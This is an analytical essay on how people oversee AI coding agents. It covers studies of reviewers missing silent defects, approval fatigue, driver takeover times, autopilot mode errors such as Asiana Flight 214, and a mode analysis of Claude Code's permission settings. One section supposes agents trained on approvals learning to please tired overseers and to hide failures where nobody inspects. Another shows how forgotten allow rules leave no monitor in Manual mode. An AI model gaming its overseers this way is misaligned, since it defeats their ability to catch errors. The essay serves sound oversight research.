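Getting people to look properly, the easy remedy that approval fatigue suggests, may not be enough. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people who did look, and most of them still missed the error.

In one study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills were asked to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Two of the agent's solutions were correct. Two had a visible defect, which made the automatic checks fail and was pointed out in a comment. The other two had a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the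 agent for as long as they liked.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix it, or 79%, they still rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers showed participants their results after the first three tasks. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, but their confidence barely changed.

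In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one thing to evaluate the agent's code beyond running the required checks. In one task, the agent wrote a function to total a customer's charges that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. To find the error, a participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund, and notice that the balance wasn't zero.

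The researchers traced how far people got:

| What happened | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 of 71 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from it | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test.)

The largest loss came between the first two steps. In 23 tasks, people made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. These checks feel like monitoring, and they probably helped keep confidence high because none revealed a problem. In five tasks, people had the evidence on the screen and misread it.

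Four of the six solutions were defective, so rarity can't explain these misses. Ability explains some of them. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though those groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants also had little at stake, as one of them acknowledged.

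A visible failure seemed to make people more alert for a short time. They fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came immediately after a visible one, but in only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct solution came in between. If this holds up, a single success is enough to undo that extra alertness.

But only six people produced those 11 tasks, and one more success would have doubled the lower figure. Across all tasks, people did about equally well whether the silent defect came before or after the visible one (39% and 40%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, and it is probably best to treat it as a good idea to test in a larger experiment.

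### When an approval becomes a training signal

So far, a careless approval has harmed only the task at hand. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that it can also make later oversight worse, by affecting both the person and the agent. (Passi also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy* and the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, so these three works don't represent independent opinions.)

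The "human in the loop" has been traced to three older practices. In aviation, the human is there to prevent harm; in debates about autonomous weapons, to authorise grave actions; and in machine learning, to supply feedback from which a model learns. An agent's user may now do all three by clicking "approve", since a developer can also treat that click as a sign that the agent did well.

The argument is that as people who rely on agents lose practice and grow tired, they approve more and examine less. If developers train or evaluate the agent on approvals, it will tend to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Those make the next user even less likely to look closely. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever the measured goal, approval, differs from the real one, correct work that somebody has properly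 checked. In a worse version, an agent learns what its overseer is unlikely to inspect and leaves its failures there.

Anthropic's figures suggest that approvals could be a poor guide to whether a command is safe. Late in a session, testers approved about 95% of clearly dangerous commands, while ordinary users approve 97% of all prompts. If the two groups are comparable, which they may not be, a developer who rewarded the agent for each approval would reward dangerous commands at almost the same rate as routine ones.

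Mitchell and her co-authors call the loop "potential" and don't cite an agent that has gone through it. Their closest evidence is that chatbot users prefer and trust models that flatter them. Developers can also learn from other signals, including failed tests and rejected plans. Users reject 39% of plans, so developers learn far more from a plan review than from a permission click, although mostly about what the user wanted. How serious the loop is therefore depends on how much weight developers give approvals in training, which outsiders generally can't see.

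They answer three objections. One is that the effects on people are modest and will fade as users adapt, as they did with search engines. They reply, convincingly, that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to follow many steps as they happen. Their other reply, that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt, is less convincing because it doesn't show that people are failing to adapt. For lasting mental decline, they rely partly on users' own reports and on a brain-recording study of people writing essays with AI, which they describe as initial evidence.

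Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem by giving users clearer explanations and fuller logs. The researchers partly agree, but explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust, and require attention that users are already running out of. They therefore propose changes to working arrangements as well as to interfaces. The five cases in *Looks Fine to Me* where people misread the decisive evidence support this reservation about better tools.

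The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. *Doing, watching and standing by* answers that nobody has demonstrated this yet and that current rules require oversight. It adds that training on human preferences inherits the weaknesses of the people expressing them, and that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, so people have less opportunity to correct them. This last point may be true, but it weakens the argument about human preferences, because approvals that aren't used in training can't corrupt it.

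### From approving to interrupting

People adapt to agents, but it is debatable whether they become better overseers. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 did most of their oversight before the agent ran, by setting limits on what it could do and working out a plan with it, and afterwards, by reviewing the result. They rarely watched it work, and most looked at its reasoning only when something prompted them to. One had concluded that critiquing every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast".

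This worked partly because the developers gave agents small tasks whose results they could check quickly. It also relied on shortcuts. Several developers treated the agreed plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, which fails when an agent departs from its plan. When working with an unfamiliar programming library, some simply trusted the agent. One exception was a developer who read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that depended on that developer knowing how the code worked.

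Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows a similar change on a much larger scale. The company analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the product still asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Meanwhile the share of turns in which they interrupted the agent rose from 5% among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

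In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users still oversee their agents, but have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anything safer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* was more skeptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones; they still leave about nine turns in ten uninterrupted.

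The increase could also be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counted interruptions per turn, and experienced users' turns may contain more actions. Suppose a new user's turn contains 10 actions and an experienced user's contains 20. Interrupting 5% of the new user's turns would mean one interruption for every 200 actions, and interrupting 9% of the experienced user's turns would mean one for every 222, so the experienced user would interrupt slightly less often per action. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more input from them.

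The two groups may also contain different kinds of people. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let an agent run.

Their reasons for interrupting resemble those in the survey by Wu and colleagues. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The second, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. Some people stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone, or because their requirements had changed. None of the common reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about danger, although some corrections may have prevented harm. People seem to interrupt mainly as operators, to steer the work towards what they want.

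Some of the responsibility for noticing trouble has moved to the agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent detects that it is unsure, but it would not have helped the engineer, whose agent showed no doubt about deleting the table.

How much people lose by giving up step-by-step approval depends on how well they did it before. If they would catch only about one dangerous command in seven, as the testers did, the loss is small, and the attention they save could be more useful elsewhere. But they may not use it to watch the agent. The developers in the interview study mostly didn't, and one person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment watched YouTube while the agent worked.

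An interruption also comes later than a refusal. Rejecting a command saves the table, but by the time the engineer interrupts, it may already be gone. In its data from customers who build their own agents, Anthropic classified only 0.8% of actions as irreversible, so most mistakes could in principle be undone. At the engineer's forty commands a day, that rate would still mean one irreversible action about every three working days.

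Experienced users are probably better at keeping an agent on course than beginners who approve one command after another. They have less protection against a single harmful action than approval prompts were supposed to provide, though perhaps not much less than the prompts provided in practice. Because they let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong, they have mostly stopped being monitors and become fallbacks. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button only helps someone who can tell when to press it.

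## Standing by to take over

A fallback still has work to do after pressing pause. When the engineer stopped her agent, customers still couldn't log in, and she had to find out what had happened before she could fix anything. Researchers have studied this kind of handover most closely in cars, where a driver who has been reading email may get a few seconds' notice to start driving again.

### From noticing to steady control

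A takeover has five stages. Suppose a chime sounds while a driver is reading. He notices it, looks up and works out where the other cars are (reorienting), decides to brake rather than swerve, presses the pedal, and then keeps the car steady until the danger has passed. The stages overlap, since his foot can move while he is still looking around, but adding them up is a fair approximation. He succeeds if

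notice + reorient + decide + act + stabilise < time budget

The left-hand side is his **takeover time**. The **time budget** runs from the first sign of a problem to the moment when nobody can prevent the harm any more.

It is tempting to check this condition with averages. Suppose a car gives its drivers 7 seconds and they take 6.4 seconds on average, which seems to leave a little to spare. But nobody can take less than no time at all, while a few people take very long, so the distribution has a long tail on the slow side. In this invented example, the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, with a median of 5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.7. Then

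mean = 5 × e^(0.7² / 2) ≈ 6.4 seconds

share late = 1 − Φ(ln(7/5) / 0.7) ≈ 32%

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Nearly a third of the drivers are late, although the average driver is on time. To get the share down to 5%, the designer would have to allow about 16 seconds, and to get it down to 1%, about 25.

The numbers are made up, but *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, found that takeover times typically have this long slow tail.

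### What the driving studies timed

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* that drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a takeover request or a sudden hazard, across 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In nearly all of these studies, timing ended when the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button, so the times leave out the last stage of a takeover, stabilising the car.

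Some of the experiments varied one condition at a time, which gives a better idea of what causes delay:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on response time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | +0.29 s |
| Having a takeover request at all | −0.58 s |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | −1.00 s |

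Drivers given a longer warning take longer to respond. Zhang and colleagues explain this by the difference between how fast people can respond and how fast they want to. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat. A response time of three seconds therefore doesn't show that the driver needed three seconds. It also doesn't show that he could have taken over equally well in two, since several studies found that hurried drivers braked or steered dangerously hard.

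A phone slows the driver's takeover mostly because the driver has to move their arms back to the controls. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which this movement took longer than perceiving and understanding the request. An engineer's hands are already on the keyboard, so this part of the delay has no real counterpart in her work, and the driving times don't apply to her directly.

The 2.7-second average is probably too low. It leaves out participants who never reacted. Most of the experiments also had people take over repeatedly. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator study at Delft University of Technology, each participant practised for ten minutes and then went through nine takeovers, with each request coming 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. A driver who hasn't had to take over for months is much less prepared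 than those participants were.

On the other hand, a simulator crash hurts nobody, so people may react more slowly than they would on a road. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had reported from real cars. Those drivers were probably paid to watch the road, so they would have been monitors as well as fallbacks. The simulator average could therefore be too high or too low, depending on which drivers it is meant to represent.

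*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied non-urgent takeovers, such as those at a planned motorway exit. According to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task, and took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control. Nobody was hurrying them, so the slowest may have been finishing what they were doing, although the magazine writes that drivers "needed" this long. The researchers' advice to design for the whole range is still right, because a driver's lack of response doesn't show whether he is finishing something or asleep.

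Experimenters often give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over. Liang and colleagues doubt that this is enough, partly because an early study that used it found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation. They also think the time should not be fixed. In one study, 7 seconds was suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. If a warning comes much too early, the driver looks up, sees nothing wrong and may dismiss it as a false alarm, so more time improves outcomes only up to a point. They propose that the car should predict how long the particular driver will take and add a buffer. This requires a good prediction of a time that varies a lot.

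### Touching the controls and having control

A driver can have both hands on the wheel within a second or two without knowing why he has to take over. Liang and colleagues report that the time people take to get physically ready hardly changes between situations, probably because the response is close to a reflex. They therefore measure the time to the first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10%. This is a better measure, but it does not show whether the driver then avoids the hazard.

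In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 assistance, which the driver has to supervise throughout. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was catching up with the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum safety margin was lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before.

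Their margin is the time to collision, the gap between the two cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. If the gap is *s*, the closing speed is *c*, and the driver brakes so that the closing speed falls by *b* each second, the time to collision changes at a rate of

−1 + sb / c²

With a gap of 30 metres closing at 10 metres per second, the driver has 3 seconds before a collision. If he brakes at 2 m/s², this margin at first still shrinks by 0.4 seconds per second, even though he has noticed, decided and acted. For the margin to start growing immediately, he has to brake harder than the square of the closing speed divided by the gap, or about 3.3 m/s².

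In the 2,031 cases, drivers took a median of about 2.1 seconds after the handover to resolve the conflict, and roughly a quarter of the conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds. Wang and Zhou counted a conflict as resolved once the margin had been back to its earlier level, or the car had stopped gaining on the one ahead, for at least a second. Someone who had been reading would presumably need longer. These drivers were already supposed to be watching the road, and in about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, they had started to brake or steer before the assistance switched off.

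The 78.5% doesn't mean that people drive worse than the assistance. Drivers tend to intervene when a situation is deteriorating, and it might have deteriorated further without them. Wang and Zhou also note that the cause could partly be the brakes or what the car ahead did next. The recordings do establish that measurement shouldn't stop at the moment of handover.

Liang and colleagues give a rough idea of how much extra time to allow. They subtracted drivers' typical response time, 2.65 seconds on average, from the time budgets recommended in ten studies. This left 6 seconds for everything after the first input, more than twice the response time. Even that may be too little, because in eight of the ten studies the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. The researchers might have recommended more time if they had tested longer budgets.

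### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

Regulators have had to settle on a number anyway. UN Regulation 157, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), as amended, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways at up to 130 km/h. When such a car reaches its limits, it issues a "transition demand", which has to become more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car waits until at least 10 seconds after the demand began, then starts a manoeuvre that brings it to a stop.

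The rule can tolerate late drivers because the car has to keep driving during the ten seconds, and then stops by itself if nobody has taken over. At 130 km/h, it covers about 360 metres before it starts to stop. The rule therefore does not show that people can take over within ten seconds. In the invented example above, 16% of drivers would still be late.

The regulation also requires more than a hand on the wheel as proof of control. During a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance because he is looking mainly at the road ahead. He can also override the system by steering or braking firmly enough. Before any demand, the car must keep checking that he is available, using at least two signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement.

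The driver's guaranteed ten seconds do not apply in a severe failure, when the car may begin to stop at once. The car may then be unable to meet all of the regulation's requirements, though it must still try to hand over safely. So the driver can lose the guaranteed time when the car is least able to keep driving safely while he takes over. A wider draft regulation on automated driving systems counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026).

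### Losing the picture and losing the skill

People who have been out of the loop can be slow to take over for two reasons that are easy to confuse. They may not know what is going on, or they may know but have forgotten how to deal with it. Someone can lose track of a situation within minutes, and a good summary can catch them up. Skills probably fade over weeks or years, and reading a summary won't restore them.

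Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that recommended or made the choice. Some people decided everything themselves, some approved or vetoed the program's choices, and some only watched it decide. Then the program failed and everyone had to carry on alone. People who had worked with more automation took longer to decide.

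They had noticed the basic facts about as well as the others, but understood less of what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working on the problem to passively receiving the answer. The experiment was too short for anyone to have forgotten how to choose a route, so lost skill can't explain the delay. People who kept more of the decision for themselves lost less awareness. This suggests that approving choices can help if it makes a person think about them, which approving them unread, as the engineer did, wouldn't do.

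*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved performance while the automation worked, but worsened situation awareness and performance after a failure. These harms were most likely when automation went from helping people interpret information to choosing what to do. AI agents are well past that point, since they choose the action and then carry it out.

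Most of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks, often with students who had known the system for an hour or two. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the same idea with licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control room simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year that the study was not a proper test, because their prediction is about what happens when the automation itself fails.

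An experiment with few professional crews can easily miss a real effect, so the null result doesn't refute the laboratory work. But control room operators have years of training, written procedures and colleagues beside them, and these may be enough to keep them aware of what the plant is doing. The challenge is best read as a warning against assuming that a given amount of automation reduces everyone's awareness equally. It is less reassuring for the engineer, who works alone on a database she has never seen in its new form.

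Skill is harder to study because researchers have to wait for it to fade. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight suspicious spots. They compared examinations that doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced.

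Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The rate fell by about a fifth, a drop that chance alone would rarely produce. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so they had already learned the skill.

However, the study was observational. Nobody assigned patients at random to the earlier or later period, or to examination with or without AI once it was available. If doctors tended to use the AI on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer to find. Changes in workload could also have affected the results. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but couldn't adjust for unrecorded ones.

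Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. They might have become used to a computer pointing things out and searched less thoroughly without it, in which case a reminder could restore their performance in a day. Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma. The study is a good reason to measure people's unassisted performance regularly, but it is much weaker as evidence of how fast skill decays.

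Few such measurements exist for people who oversee AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people who rely on AI while learning a task may never acquire the skill they would need to step in, much as Bainbridge feared for the next generation of plant operators. But it is a position paper and adds no new measurements.

### When the work can be paused

The engineer can usually pause a software agent while she thinks, whereas a driver can't pause a car at 130 km/h. This removes the worst of the time pressure and is the biggest reason not to apply the driving numbers to office work. She can stop the agent before she understands the whole database, as long as she notices the trouble and presses a key before the next harmful command runs. She can then take the remaining stages more slowly.

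Pausing stops the agent but doesn't undo the damage, so customers stay locked out while she reads the log. The obvious remedy is to restore last night's backup, but every order that comes in this morning makes the backup more out of date. Stopping halfway through a move can also leave some records in the old database and some in the new one, which may be worse than finishing the move or never starting it. Her time budget is longer than a driver's but still limited, and she may not know how long it is.

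In some settings a pause may come too late to help. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, warn that when agents delegate work to other agents, less time passes between a failure and its consequences. They also expect opaque, changing systems to erode the operator's understanding of what is going on. If so, agents make the takeover condition harder to meet, because the operator needs longer to reorient and has less time to do so. The warning comes from a review of testing practices, and the researchers leave measuring human supervision to later work.

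For most office work, the slow stage is reorienting. In the earlier example, the engineer needed a minute to read a command properly, so she could review all twelve she had approved in twelve minutes. If an agent had taken 400 actions while she was in meetings, reading them all that carefully would take nearly seven hours. Nobody will do that during an outage, so she will look for the few actions that could explain the fault, and how long that takes depends on whether her first guess is right. Repair times are therefore likely to have a long slow tail too, and an average would be as misleading for her as it is for drivers.

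Studies show that programmers need time to resume even their own work after an interruption. Parnin and Rugaber (2011), in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analysed 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers. The programmers started editing again within a minute only about one time in ten. Most first looked through other parts of the code to recall what they had been doing. An engineer taking over from an agent has no memory of doing the work, although the agent may have left a more complete log than most programmers leave for themselves.

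People seem to learn less about code when AI writes it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and let half of them use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which is most of what a person standing by to take over has to do. But the quiz came straight after a short task, so it measured what people had failed to learn and doesn't show whether experts forget what they already know.

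AI-written code isn't necessarily harder for a stranger to work with. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) had developers add a feature to a web application, some with AI assistance and some without. Different developers then extended that code without AI. They took about as long and did about as well with either kind of code. The AI assistants helped a developer who was still writing the program, so the result might differ for code that an agent produced alone.

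The results of the two experiments are consistent if engineers who delegate mainly lose the advantage of having written the code themselves. The person who wrote a piece of software can normally repair it faster than a colleague because they remember why it works as it does. An engineer who delegated the writing may know little more about the code than the colleague does, even though her name is on it and people will call her first when it breaks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes developers as "cognitively distant" from the code they have to review, and repairing code requires more understanding than approving it.

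She doesn't always have to recover that understanding before she acts. Restoring the backup might take ten minutes and would bring the login page back without her learning which command broke it. It would also erase whatever customers had done since the night before. Whether that is acceptable depends on what they did, which the agent's log may not record.

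## Knowing who is in control

At 10:45 the engineer knew the problem had become hers because a colleague told her. A change in who is responsible is often harder to notice. In the middle of a task, a machine can hand a duty back to a person, or take one over, while the person carries on as before.

A **mode** is a setting that determines what a machine does by itself and how it responds to a person's actions. **Mode awareness** means knowing what the automation is doing now, what it will do next, and what is left to the person. A **mode error** is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the machine is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* treats this as a joint breakdown, because the person has to lose track of the mode and the machine has to respond to the same input differently in different modes.

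With simpler machines, a mode error mattered only if the person did something wrong. When automation works alone for long stretches, a person can also go wrong by doing nothing, while waiting for the machine to do a job that is now their own.

### What pilots knew about their autopilots

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 737 from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had considerable experience with the aircraft, and six were finishing their training on it. Few had trouble with routine tasks such as entering a new route.

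Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, this aircraft's autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, pushes the thrust levers forward again if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots didn't mention disconnecting it. One of the four who did thought it was standard procedure and didn't know the reason for it. A few of those who got it wrong could describe the autothrottle's behaviour correctly after the flight, so they had the knowledge but hadn't used it, which Sarter and Woods call "inert" knowledge.

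Later, the pilots had to explain how to leave the automatic approach mode if a controller told them to turn away from other traffic. Three pilots knew all three ways to do it, and seven knew none.

These were mostly answers to questions, and the error rate in a real aborted takeoff could be lower, because a pilot who felt the levers move under his hand might work out what was happening. The study was also small and covered one type of aircraft. But its main pattern is believable, because pilots practise routine tasks on every flight and may go years without aborting a takeoff.

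Sarter and Woods blamed both gaps in pilots' understanding and displays that made the automation's behaviour hard to interpret. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* divides the problem into misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, and failing to predict what it will do.

Prediction is hardest when a mode changes as a side effect of something else. Sarter and Woods give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude when the pilot selected a lower one, the selection also activated a descent mode that set the engines to idle. He probably didn't realise how close he was to the old target, and the crew discovered the problem only 10 seconds before impact.

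### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 291 passengers died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777. An instructor sat beside him as the monitoring pilot, and a first officer observed from behind. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives its official account in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

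The aircraft was too high on its approach. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called "flight level change". Less than a minute earlier, he had set the target altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was already below that altitude, so the automation began a climb.

The pilot flying disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. This stopped the climb, but moving the levers also switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it doesn't control speed. The display showed the change for ten seconds, according to *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015), but none of the three pilots noticed. The airline's procedures required the pilot flying to call out that he had selected flight level change, but he hadn't, and the instructor was probably busy with the flaps.

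The crew then came close to correcting the mistake by accident. With the autopilot off, turning off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, would have made the autothrottle control speed again. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* notes that the crew turned each one off but never had both off at the same time.

At 500 feet, the aircraft was at its target speed of 137 knots, but only momentarily, because it was still slowing down. The engines were at idle, and it was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of the 700 it needed. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), a detailed retelling of the official report, reports that the instructor called out that they were "on glidepath". Rosenkrans reports that the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed, and the pilot flying took at least 24. By the time the instructor added power, the aircraft was about 90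 feet up and could no longer climb away.

The pilot flying had believed that the autothrottle was "always working". It had a feature that would activate it and add power if the aircraft became too slow, but this feature did not work in HOLD. He told investigators he was "astonished" that the system had let the speed fall so far, according to AOPA, an American pilots' association. NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt said the documentation did not make the exception clear anywhere. However, a ground instructor said he had warned a group of students, including this pilot, about it. If so, a classroom warning about an exception is weak protection.

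The two pilots were also confused about who should decide to abandon the landing. Rosenkrans reports that each thought the decision was the other's responsibility, possibly because the airline's policies were inconsistent. The NTSB investigators called this "role confusion".

The mode error doesn't explain the accident by itself. The crew had already managed the descent badly, they were tired, and the airspeed was on the instruments in front of them. But a busy pilot who believes a machine is holding the speed has a reason to look at something else.

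### Finding disagreements with two diagrams

In 2002, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a method for finding such disagreements before they cause an accident. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, developed a closely related method at about the same time.

An analyst draws one diagram of the machine, with a state for each mode and an arrow for each event that changes it. A second diagram shows what the person believes about the machine. The analyst starts both in matching states and runs them through the same events. If *m* is the machine's state, *b* is the believed state and *e* is the next event, then

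(m, b) → (M(m, e), B(b, e))

where M and B are the rules for following the arrows in each diagram. If the person can't perceive an event, *b* stays where it is. Any pair the two diagrams can reach, and in which they disagree about something important, is a potential mode error.

For Flight 214, the important question is who controls the speed:

| Event | In the aircraft | In the pilot's belief | Match? |
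|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects flight level change | Automation | Automation | Yes |
| He disconnects the autopilot and pulls the levers to idle | Pilot | Automation | No |
| The crew turns off one flight director | Pilot | Automation | No |
| The crew turns off both together (this never happened) | Automation | Automation | Yes |

The pilot's diagram has only one state, in which the automation always controls the speed, so it doesn't match the aircraft, which has two. Training could teach him the missing state, or Boeing could remove the transition to that state by making the autothrottle protect the speed in HOLD as well.

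It also matters which way the pilot is mistaken about who controls the speed. If he wrongly thinks the automation is controlling it, the speed is unattended. If he wrongly thinks the job is his, he and the automation may work against each other, but the speed is at least being controlled.

Real autopilots have too many combinations to check by hand. Rushby analysed the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner with a model checker, a program that tries every reachable combination. It found a sequence in which a pilot's adjustment cancels the automatic levelling-off at the chosen altitude, so the aircraft keeps climbing.

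The belief diagram is the method's weak point. An analyst can base it on training manuals or expert advice, but people misremember manuals, and two pilots may believe different things. The method can therefore show that a particular belief would be wrong, but not how many people hold it.

### The permission modes of a coding agent

The same method works for Claude Code, the coding agent whose approval prompts came up earlier. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes, three of which matter most here. In Manual mode, the agent asks the user before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. In bypass mode, nearly everything runs without a check.

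The user is therefore the monitor in Manual mode, and the classifier is in auto mode. In bypass mode, nobody monitors unless the user chooses to watch. The user remains the operator and the fallback in all three modes. Anthropic's test suggests that the classifier catches more dangerous commands than people do, but the question here is whether users know which of the two is monitoring.

The analysis below is of Anthropic's documented rules. It doesn't show that users are confused, and the product may display more than the documentation describes.

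| Transition | What changes for the user | What tells the user |
|---|---|---|
| A new session starts in auto mode by default | The classifier is the monitor from the start | A notice the first time, then the status bar |
| The user switches from Manual to auto | The user stops being the monitor | The status bar; no confirmation step |
| The classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session | The user becomes the monitor again | A prompt about the next action |
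| The user approves that action | The classifier becomes the monitor again | Anthropic describes no separate notice |
| The user switches from auto to Manual | The user becomes the monitor, except for commands covered by the user's own allow rules | The status bar names the mode, not the rules |
| The user enables bypass mode for the first time | Nobody has to monitor | A warning that the user must accept; later sessions skip it |

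The most serious disagreement arises when the user switches from auto to Manual. Many users write broad allow rules, such as one that lets any Python command run without a prompt. Anthropic drops these rules in auto mode because the classifier would otherwise never see the commands that can do the most damage, and restores them when the user leaves auto mode.

Suppose the engineer wrote such a rule months ago and has forgotten it. She is working in auto mode when she needs to move the live database. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, so she switches to Manual. Who checks the agent's next Python command?

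| Mode | By the documented rules | In her belief |
|---|---|---|
| Auto | The classifier | The classifier |
| Manual, with her old rule restored | Nobody | She does |

The status bar correctly shows "manual mode on", but the agent now runs "python3 setup.py" without asking her. In auto mode, the classifier, which blocks production migrations by default, would have reviewed that command. By switching to a mode she thought was more careful, she has removed the only check.

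This error happens only if she has forgotten the rule, and someone who wrote it last week probably remembers it. Such rules are also useful because they save people from constant prompts. But they are common, so the conditions for the error are common too.

The return to manual approval after repeated blocks is less dangerous. Suppose the classifier blocks three commands in a row and the agent starts asking the engineer for approval. She approves one action and expects a prompt for the next, but her approval has restarted auto mode, so no prompt comes. Although she is wrong about her role, the classifier is still checking the agent's actions.

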